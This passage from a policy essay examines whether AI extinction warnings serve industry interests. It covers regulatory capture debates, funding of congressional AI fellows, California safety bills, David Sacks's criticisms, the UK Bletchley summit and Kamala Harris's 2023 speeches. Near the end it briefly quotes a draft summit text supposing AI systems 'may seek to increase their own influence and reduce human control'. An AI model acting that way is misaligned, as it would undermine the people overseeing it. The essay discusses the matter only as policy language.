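Other critics thought the companies did want regulation, because it would hurt their competitors more. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, since an audit takes lawyers and engineers whether a company is large or small. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. If the startup closes, the large company has one fewer rival, which may be worth the cost of complying. People call this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned the rules meant to control it to its own advantage.

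In the Los Angeles Times article *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised Congress to read every company's proposal with one question in mind: "What will it mean for their profits?"

People disagreed about whether licensing would favour the leading AI companies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico report (Bordelon, 2023), quotes Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who expected that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had funded the Center for AI Safety, wrote to Politico that rules for the most advanced models would fall on companies with vast resources and give an advantage to startups building less dangerous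 systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, disagreed with Levine and thought limits on who could do "risky" work would favour the companies already in the lead.

Raji and Levine were describing different laws. Raji is right about who suffers if everyone who trains an AI model needs a licence, but Levine has the better argument if the law applies only to the largest developers, although a growing startup might still fear reaching the threshold. The AI companies also disagreed about licensing. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

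The question came up again in July 2026, when Altman proposed an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get certified, while startups and open-source developers would struggle.

### Hype and investment

Critics who call the extinction warnings hype think they attract investment in roughly this way. An executive warns that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and an investor concludes that it will also be powerful enough to do almost any job and buys in before someone else does. Swoboda and colleagues thought ChatGPT itself was a simpler explanation for the investment boom of 2023.

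Anthropic in 2026 is a more suggestive case. Karpf writes that while Amodei was calling for slower development, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products. But a company can make both statements without one helping the other, and investors who believed in a market that size would have little need of an extinction warning to persuade them to buy shares.

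The warnings also have a commercial cost. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), one of Amodei's critics blames him for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has added to opposition to data centres and may be making business harder for the whole industry. Companies might still benefit, since a warning that frightens voters might also excite investors. But a company that wanted only to impress investors could promise to cure cancer without mentioning extinction.

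### Competition between nations

*Nature*'s editors feared a rivalry between nations. That rivalry would help companies only if officials distrusted a foreign rival more than they distrusted AI. Officials would then support their own country's developers and hesitate to regulate them, and the rush to compete would increase the danger from AI.

Evidence for this would be officials citing AI's power to destroy humanity as a reason to build it first. Amodei is not an official, but he comes close to making that argument. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China, which also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he also concludes from the same danger that Washington should coordinate with Beijing on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline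 with China for reporting AI incidents. Fear of extinction can therefore be a reason to cooperate as well as to compete, a possibility the editors did not allow for.

The rivalry between the United States and China did not depend on the warnings. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before either 2023 text appeared. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has argued for winning the AI race while rejecting fears of extinction. In Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026), he treats pessimism about AI as a handicap. This fits the pattern Nathan Sears described, in which concern about a rival nation displaces concern about humanity, better than the one *Nature*'s editors feared.

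### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington

The evidence that a small, well-funded group set the agenda comes mainly from Politico, where Bordelon reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022.

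Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. RAND, a large think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In April one of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, circulated a licensing plan and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said about 40 congressional staff members had seen it.

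Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also had personal and financial ties to the companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

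The funders and their grantees rejected this. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening or placing the fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no particular policy goals and did not select people for their belief in long-term risks. RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its analysis, and that Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished.

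Zwetsloot's reply is not entirely convincing, because Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. But Bordelon does not identify any bill that a fellow changed, and Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, called the influence covert, which is too strong, because Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its website. The clearest sign of an effect is a remark by Senator Mitt Romney, who said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But persuading a senator at a hearing, as Alstott did, is a normal way to influence Congress.

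Politico's reporting supports the claim that the two sides had unequal influence, but not that the critics were shut out. Raji had attended a closed Senate forum on AI the month before, and civil rights groups held their own briefing at the Capitol with Senator Cory Booker. Raji complained that the other side had more money and was far better coordinated, and the grants are evidence for both points. Venkatasubramanian thought this might matter even in an open debate, because Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so whoever was best organized at that moment would have an outsized effect.

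The advantage did not last. Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (December 2023) that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI staff in Congress, through a science nonprofit. By 2024, according to a Politico report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against rules for the most advanced models, joined by Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by such models, now said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them.

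The companies that lobbied against these rules also spent more on lobbying than the ones most associated with the warnings. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that in a single year Meta spent $26 million and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined.

### Companies that resisted the warnings or the rules

In 2023, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction critique from inside the industry. They played down existential risk and wanted more attention on current problems, which suggests that extinction warnings were not simply good for the AI business. They also had commercial reasons. Cohere was much smaller than OpenAI and had more to fear from expensive rules, while Meta was releasing models for anyone to download, which strict controls on powerful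 AI might have stopped. A critic who discounts Altman's fear because it suits OpenAI should also discount Clegg's reassurances, since they suited Meta.

The warnings also led to legislation that AI companies disliked. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety testing for many advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After Anthropic obtained changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

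A year later Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom that August to argue against rules that might drive startups out of California. Lehane did not name the bill, but AI News reported in *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* that it covered only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It would therefore not have applied to the startups OpenAI was defending.

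OpenAI opposed the first major state bill on catastrophic risk, which fits poorly with the expectation of Lazar and colleagues that company leaders would use the warnings to obtain regulation that would cement their power. OpenAI's opposition doesn't fully refute them, because a company that wanted to crush small rivals would have little use for a law that exempts those rivals. But the exemption also makes Anthropic's support harder to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei seems to have been aware of the suspicion, and told an interviewer in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

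OpenAI's behaviour fits somewhat better with *Nature*'s account, in which companies talk about distant dangers and avoid binding rules in the present. Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that Altman had once come to Washington to support broad regulation and that OpenAI was now trying to avoid it. But the rules it was fighting here concerned the same danger its chief executive had warned about. If the warning was meant to keep regulators away, it failed in California, where legislators took it seriously enough to pass a bill.

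### David Sacks and the 2023 critics

The claim that extinction warnings serve companies first came mostly from people who wanted stricter control of those companies. By 2025 the most powerful person making it was David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar". Conservative media had picked up the theme early. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's report on the fellows as a story about a "left-wing" network backed by billionaires.

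In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the charge "perplexing", and Amodei answered that Senate Bill 53 exempted startups.

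The next month Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had traced more than $1 billion from a few donors to work on existential risk. That total covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, so Sacks was wrong to treat all of it as propaganda. He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap can't show what effect the donors' money had.

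Open Philanthropy replied to Fortune that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, gave a better answer when he said that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the fears the billionaires talked about. The October 2025 test of campaign messages supports him, since extinction scored lowest. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, the public would probably repeat the donors' message.

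Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 but kept advising Trump as a leader of the president's science and technology council. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development that September, he told them to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones building the technology. Lazar and colleagues had said much the same to the signatories in May 2023. But Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. He accused them of seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*) and of wanting an approval process that would override product liability.

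| Question | Critics in 2023 | Sacks in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the warnings? | AI companies in general | Anthropic and other large developers |
| Who loses? | People whom existing systems harm | Startups and America's position against China |
| Does the public have good reason to distrust AI? | Yes, because of harms already happening | Mostly not, because donors paid for the fear |
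| What should governments do? | Require disclosure, hold companies liable and, for some critics, act before proof of danger | Rely on product liability, without an approval process |
| Who should make AI safe? | Regulators and the public, including affected groups | Developers, under pressure from courts and customers |

Both sides support liability, but Gebru and her colleagues demanded it along with other measures, while Sacks proposed it instead of them. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and no court could award compensation for human extinction, so Sacks's remedy makes sense only if the danger is remote. In September he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The question about profits also applies to Sacks, because he worked in venture capital, which makes its money from startups.

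Some later critics are much closer to the 2023 critics than Sacks is. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for The New Republic, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf attacked Amodei's September proposal that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors have power only because the government requires them to be there. He thought that evaluators paid much less than the engineers beside them would soon want jobs at the company, and that the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Karpf and Sacks both doubt the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, but Karpf concludes from this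 that the government should do the enforcing.

Amodei's second essay, in November, partly answered that objection. He asked Congress to write evaluators, audits and risk assessments into law, and suggested giving the government power to block the training or release of a model. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large laboratories with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs, while businesses building many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen also noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, so no regulatory capture had yet occurred.

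Sacks's objection depends largely on where the law sets its threshold. In October he had written that some ideas in a safety bill then circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had drafted, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models use about 10²⁷. That is a hundred times as many, so if computing costs the same per operation, a company could cross the threshold by spending a hundredth of what a leading laboratory spends on computing, and less each year as chips improve. Sacks has a fair point about that number, and Congress could address it by raising the threshold. But safety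 advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and a higher threshold would leave more of those unregulated.

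## The United Kingdom: a government that adopted the warning

On 26 October 2023, six days before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read the Center for AI Safety's May statement about extinction aloud at the Royal Society. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, first described more familiar dangers, such as terrorists building chemical weapons and criminals committing fraud. He then discussed "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity might lose control of AI completely. After quoting the statement, he told people not to lose sleep over this risk, since some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be very serious and many of the developers were giving the warning themselves.

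The British response counts as embracing the humanity-level frame, but only barely. Sunak treated loss of control as a real possibility and endorsed a text that calls preventing extinction a global priority. His government built its summit around two dangers, loss of control and the misuse of AI in, for example, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The classification is close because officials gave the two equal weight, and only some misuse falls within the extinction warning. Bengio's main fear, a malevolent person with a capable system, does, but most cyberattacks don't. Discrimination and the other harms the critics cared about plainly ranked lower.

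Sunak proposed no exceptional measures. He said Britain would "not rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed an AI Safety Institute to test new models and an expert panel inspired by the UN's panel on climate change. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

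TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the UK's AI Safety Institute as having about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and having tested 16 models by January 2025. But the institute depended on AI companies' cooperation. Officials first asked for the weights of the leading models, the numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface.

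### How the government came to this position

Before 2023, British officials worried mainly about the same things as the critics. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this back to a House of Commons committee that raised concerns about biased systems in 2016. Two years later, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed. The national AI strategy of 2021 left catastrophic risks to a section at the end. In July 2022, the government asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

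Tudorache thought Sunak started warning about AI in earnest only after the pause letter of March 2023. In April the government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, based on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

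The Center for AI Safety did not release its statement until six days later. Yet TIME reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked the three executives why they had signed it. They may have signed early and Sunak may have known, or the two people may have merged separate conversations. Either way, the government was publicly using the word "existential" before the statement came out, and it had been talking to three of its signatories. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

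Sunak announced the summit in June, during a visit to Washington days after the statement. Later that month he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". In September the government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The same month, Sunak's representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the official Jonathan Black, began formal talks with other countries and AI companies.

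The taskforce included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the government's technical partners for the summit. A hostile report in Byline Times (2023) noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy advised the center. Open Philanthropy, whose fellows worked in Congress, therefore had connections in London too. But Byline Times, like Politico in its reporting on Washington, did not show which decisions would have been different without these connections.

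British officials gave a more diplomatic reason for the summit's focus. Joe White, the government's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction (2023) gives the same reason, adding that officials do not mean to minimize misinformation, bias or mass automation but think existing international and domestic processes can handle them best. Many researchers and campaigners suspected that Sunak was courting technology companies and wanted a subject that would not lead to new laws. Both explanations could be true, and neither rules out that Sunak believed the warning.

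### The open letter of 30 October

Critics had been attacking the summit's scope for months. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the term "frontier model" exempted existing models from "governance, regulation, and attention" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). On 29 September, before the government had released a programme, the Oxford academic McBride (2023) published *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*.

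The best-organized protest was an open letter that more than 100 organizations and individuals sent to Sunak on 30 October, two days before the summit. Three groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions. The signatories included the main American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

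Some signatories had worked with the government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Tabitha Goldstaub, the former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Lawrence had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government created in 2018 to promote responsible uses of AI. The government quietly disbanded the board in September 2023.

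The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity". Their main complaints were that it was a closed event that marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most, and that it was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said it was neglecting problems such as algorithms that fire people, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, police forces that use discredited software to predict crime, and a handful of companies that squeeze out artists and small businesses.

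Their demands were vaguer. They wanted "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and afterwards. They did not ask for any particular law or for Sunak to drop frontier risks. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". A minister who took both seriously could accept that argument without changing anything.

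Amnesty International signed the letter and also published a sharper statement by Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithmic accountability. In his speech, Sunak had presented a crackdown on "benefit fraudsters" as an example of AI doing good. Satija replied that the Department for Work and Pensions had already tried such technology, and that it had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. This was the critics' best argument, because it concerned something the government was doing itself and could stop without anyone else's agreement. Satija wanted regulation centred on human rights and on the people AI affects. On the summit's opening day, ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, similarly called on ministers to end mass surveillance, including the spread of police facial recognition.

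The complaint about exclusion was partly right. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* guest list (2023) includes no trade union, although several of the letter's examples concerned work. But it has 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry, so "dominated by Big Tech" does not describe it very well. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy, as well as AI Now and Mozilla, which had both signed the letter. The list doesn't show who had influence at the summit.

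ITPro Today, citing an anonymous source, reports that US Vice President Kamala Harris's office helped get civil-society leaders invited. The publication expected attendees to include Deborah Raji, a critic who had complained about the funding of AI fellows in Congress.

### What changed after the letter

| | Before 30 October | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse and loss of control | The same two categories, in a version updated on 31 October |
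| Programme | One of four sessions on risk concerns society, and its description mentions bias | The same session, but its description no longer mentions bias |
| Guests | About 100 people expected | About 150 people attended, with no union on the published list |
| Joint declaration | Draft calls misuse and loss of control "the most significant" frontier risks | Final text says "substantial risks may arise" from them |

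Nothing in the published list indicates that the extra people came from the groups that had complained, so the larger attendance may not have been a concession. The session on society could not have been a response to the letter, because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023), published on 16 October, already included it.

The wording of the declaration did move in the critics' direction. Bloomberg's reporters saw a draft dated 16 October, which Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted at length in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The draft said that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", while the final text refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Gebru and her colleagues would presumably have preferred the final version, because they had objected to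 language that makes software sound like a person. But officials had planned to settle the wording by 25 October, five days before the letter, and the change could have come from ordinary diplomacy among the 28 countries that had to agree on the text, including China and the United States.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses present harms in its second and third paragraphs. It notes that AI is already used in housing, employment, education and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. It says that human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and "bias mitigation" need attention, and calls all these issues "critically important". The fourth paragraph covers frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

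Fortune (2023) read the third paragraph as an acknowledgement of people's concerns about AI's immediate impact. That is a fair reading, but the signatories did not treat the two kinds of risk equally. In that paragraph they welcomed other people's work on bias and privacy, while their own agenda, which included a work programme and further summits, covered only frontier risk.

The people who warned of extinction did not get everything they might have wanted either. The words "extinction", "existential" and "humanity" do not appear in the declaration. Governments that signed it accepted that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but not that it could threaten the species. The British government used language closer to the extinction warnings when it described the result at home. It told the UK Parliament that countries had agreed to work together "in the interest of all humanity", and Sunak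 said the summit would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

### Whether the critics influenced the government

The letter came too late to explain the government's attention to present harms. By 30 October the government had published the programme and Sunak had promised that the new institute would study "social harms like bias and misinformation". The earlier criticism is a more likely cause. Complaints about the scope had been public since July, and the session on society, which appeared in mid-October, may well have been a response to them. The government also had another reason to include the session, since it needed the support of countries that cared more about bias and inequality than about superintelligence.

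The government had clear contact with the critics. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil-society groups around the end of August, and the government held events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and others before the summit. Several critics attended the summit, and one of them, Marietje Schaake, chaired the session on society. She had told reporters just before the summit that AI was "already causing problems in the present".

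The closest match in wording also came from Schaake's session, whose summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes AI's risks to society as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This applies "existential" to threats other than human extinction, much as the Free Press signatories had done in May and as Harris did in London on the same day. But the government stated that the summaries were not British policy, and a critic had chaired the discussion, so the phrase is evidence that critics spoke at the summit, not that ministers agreed with them. Participants in the loss-of-control session concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule it out for future ones.

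Schaake was fairly satisfied with the summit. In *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, she said the programme had given "a lot of room" to known, current risks, and she hoped worried civil-society leaders would be more reassured. She also noticed that job losses barely came up until Sunak interviewed Elon Musk afterwards, which lends some support to the unions' complaint about who was missing.

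The official record does not credit the critics. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), officials report that participants wanted to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. They trace the idea of working on both to unspecified discussions before and during the summit and to Sunak's speech, in which he mentioned bias once. Governments rarely credit their critics, so the omission proves little, but the news reports from those weeks don't credit the letter either.

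The strongest evidence against the critics' influence is that the government already considered bias a problem. Parliamentary committees had been raising concerns about it since 2016, and the government had addressed it in strategy papers ever since. The government didn't need an open letter to mention bias in a declaration, so at most the critics made it harder to leave out.

By the same tests, there is much stronger evidence that the people who gave the warning influenced the government. As recently as July 2022, under an earlier prime minister, the government had asked regulators to set hypothetical risks aside. Its position changed within months of the pause letter. Sunak met three of the May signatories in person and later quoted their statement word for word. This evidence is not conclusive, because ChatGPT would probably have alarmed ministers on its own. But Sunak openly relied on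 a statement by "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", and neither his speech nor the official summary of the summit credits the critics in that way.

### From safety to security

The institute later moved away from bias. On 14 February 2025, in the week Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

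Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But its record suggests a broader focus. Fortune (2025) reported that Sunak had given it societal questions to study, and that it had invited grant applications on subjects such as AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services. An associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the closer ties with the military and argued that advanced models have security flaws that could themselves endanger the country.

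The critics' gain at Bletchley was therefore fragile. In October 2023 bias was part of the institute's job because a prime minister had said so in a speech, and 16 months later another government removed it with an announcement. The critics had won no law that would have made its removal harder. They could point to a longer-lasting result in the international scientific report that countries commissioned at Bletchley and that Bengio led. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the report as covering bias alongside loss of control, privacy and the labour market.

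Fear of extinction does not seem to be why bias was dropped. The harms Kyle put first were mostly present or near-term, and he wanted the change to help "unleash AI and grow the economy". He still included loss of control, but gave it a lower priority than Sunak had. In a written statement of 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle called it one of "the risks of tomorrow" and said that Britain could not afford to ignore dangers "from the models themselves", but he did not say that they threatened humanity. Labour had also promised to regulate the most advanced AI, but had not done so by July 2025, as Ritchie and colleagues note.

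The government had put national security and growth ahead of both camps' concerns. This is close to what Nathan Sears would have predicted, but not what the distraction critique would lead one to expect. Fortune asked the government who would now monitor bias in AI and had received no answer by the time it published.

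## The United States and the European Commission: partial acceptance

On 1 November 2023, the first day of Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI's help "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and said that such threats demanded global action.

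Harris then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and people who cannot tell fact from fiction because of disinformation. She asked of each case whether it was not existential for someone, such as the father's family ("is that not existential for his family?"), and called the disinformation existential for democracy.

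Harris hedged by presenting the danger to humanity as real but putting other harms level with it, as parts of a "full spectrum of AI risk". Her acceptance was also narrower than Sunak's. Both threats to humanity she named involve people misusing AI, and she did not mention a system escaping human control, one of the two subjects of his summit. She said the bioweapons could endanger "the lives of millions", which would be a historic catastrophe but far short of extinction.

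### From humanity to persons

In her four questions, Harris applies the word "existential" to threats against a patient, a woman, a family and a democracy, rather than humanity. The word fits some of these better than others. A democracy can cease to exist, and a man who loses his healthcare may die. The family of the jailed father suffers a terrible injustice, but its members will probably survive it. Harris may have recognized this, since she introduced the examples as threats that "feel" existential.

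The Free Press signatories had made a similar argument in May, but they contrasted their concern for particular people with Geoffrey Hinton's concern for the species. Harris expressed concern for both. In securitization theory, a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures, but Harris used the language of emergency to argue for regulation. Everything she announced was ordinary government business. She promised an AI Safety Institute to set testing standards, draft rules for the government's own use of AI, and a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. If a wrongful arrest and an engineered plague are both existential, the word no longer identifies dangers for which governments should suspend the usual rules.

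A government with limited staff has to decide what they should work on first, but Harris's "full spectrum" approach sets no priorities. Lazar and colleagues had at least argued for some. Harris could satisfy people worried about either kind of harm without saying whose concerns would have to wait.

The clearest sign of Harris's own emphasis was her announcement of the ten foundations' $200 million for work on present harms. She said the foundations had acted in response to her call. Grunewald later counted the money as a sign that funders were not neglecting those harms. If Harris did ask for it, the White House was steering money towards present harms while the extinction warning was at its most prominent.

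A White House publicity piece, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, also stressed the ways AI was "currently causing harm" and referred to the threat to humanity only as "looming risks". It recommended a New York Times article whose headline reported Harris as saying that existential harm from AI was already here.

### "Equal voice" at Bletchley Park

Harris went to the summit the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) said part of the American role was "to require that there be some understanding" of the full spectrum of risks. "Require" was a strong word to use, since another government was hosting the summit. She also said the United States had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table".

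Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute addressed ministers and company executives on the same day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The voices in that room were plainly not equal, though both Harris and Kak may have been sincere, since Harris had described a priority and Kak was describing a result.

Kak spoke mostly about the concentration of data, computing power and talent in a few companies. She said the testing commitments Sunak had just announced would stay fragile until lawmakers made them binding. She also quoted Harris as saying that the risks to an elderly person who loses healthcare coverage, or to someone falsely imprisoned, "are existential", though Harris had said only that such threats feel existential. By then a leading critic was quoting the vice president in support of the critics'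 argument, which gave that argument a standing it had lacked in May.

British officials took the American announcements calmly, at least in public. According to The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), a source in the technology department told Reuters that a US "policy blitz" during the summit was not necessarily bad, and added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

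### Meetings at the White House and in San Francisco

Critics of the AI industry had good access to President Biden and Vice President Harris in the summer of 2023. On 20 June Biden met eight outside experts in San Francisco, including Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology (Gangitano, *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, 2023). The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) described some of the guests as among Big Tech's loudest critics.

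Not every critic of Big Tech opposed the extinction warning, however. Tristan Harris, for example, had signed the pause letter. Biden was also hearing from the tech industry. The day before the meeting, he had attended two fundraisers, one cohosted by Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor and Microsoft board member.

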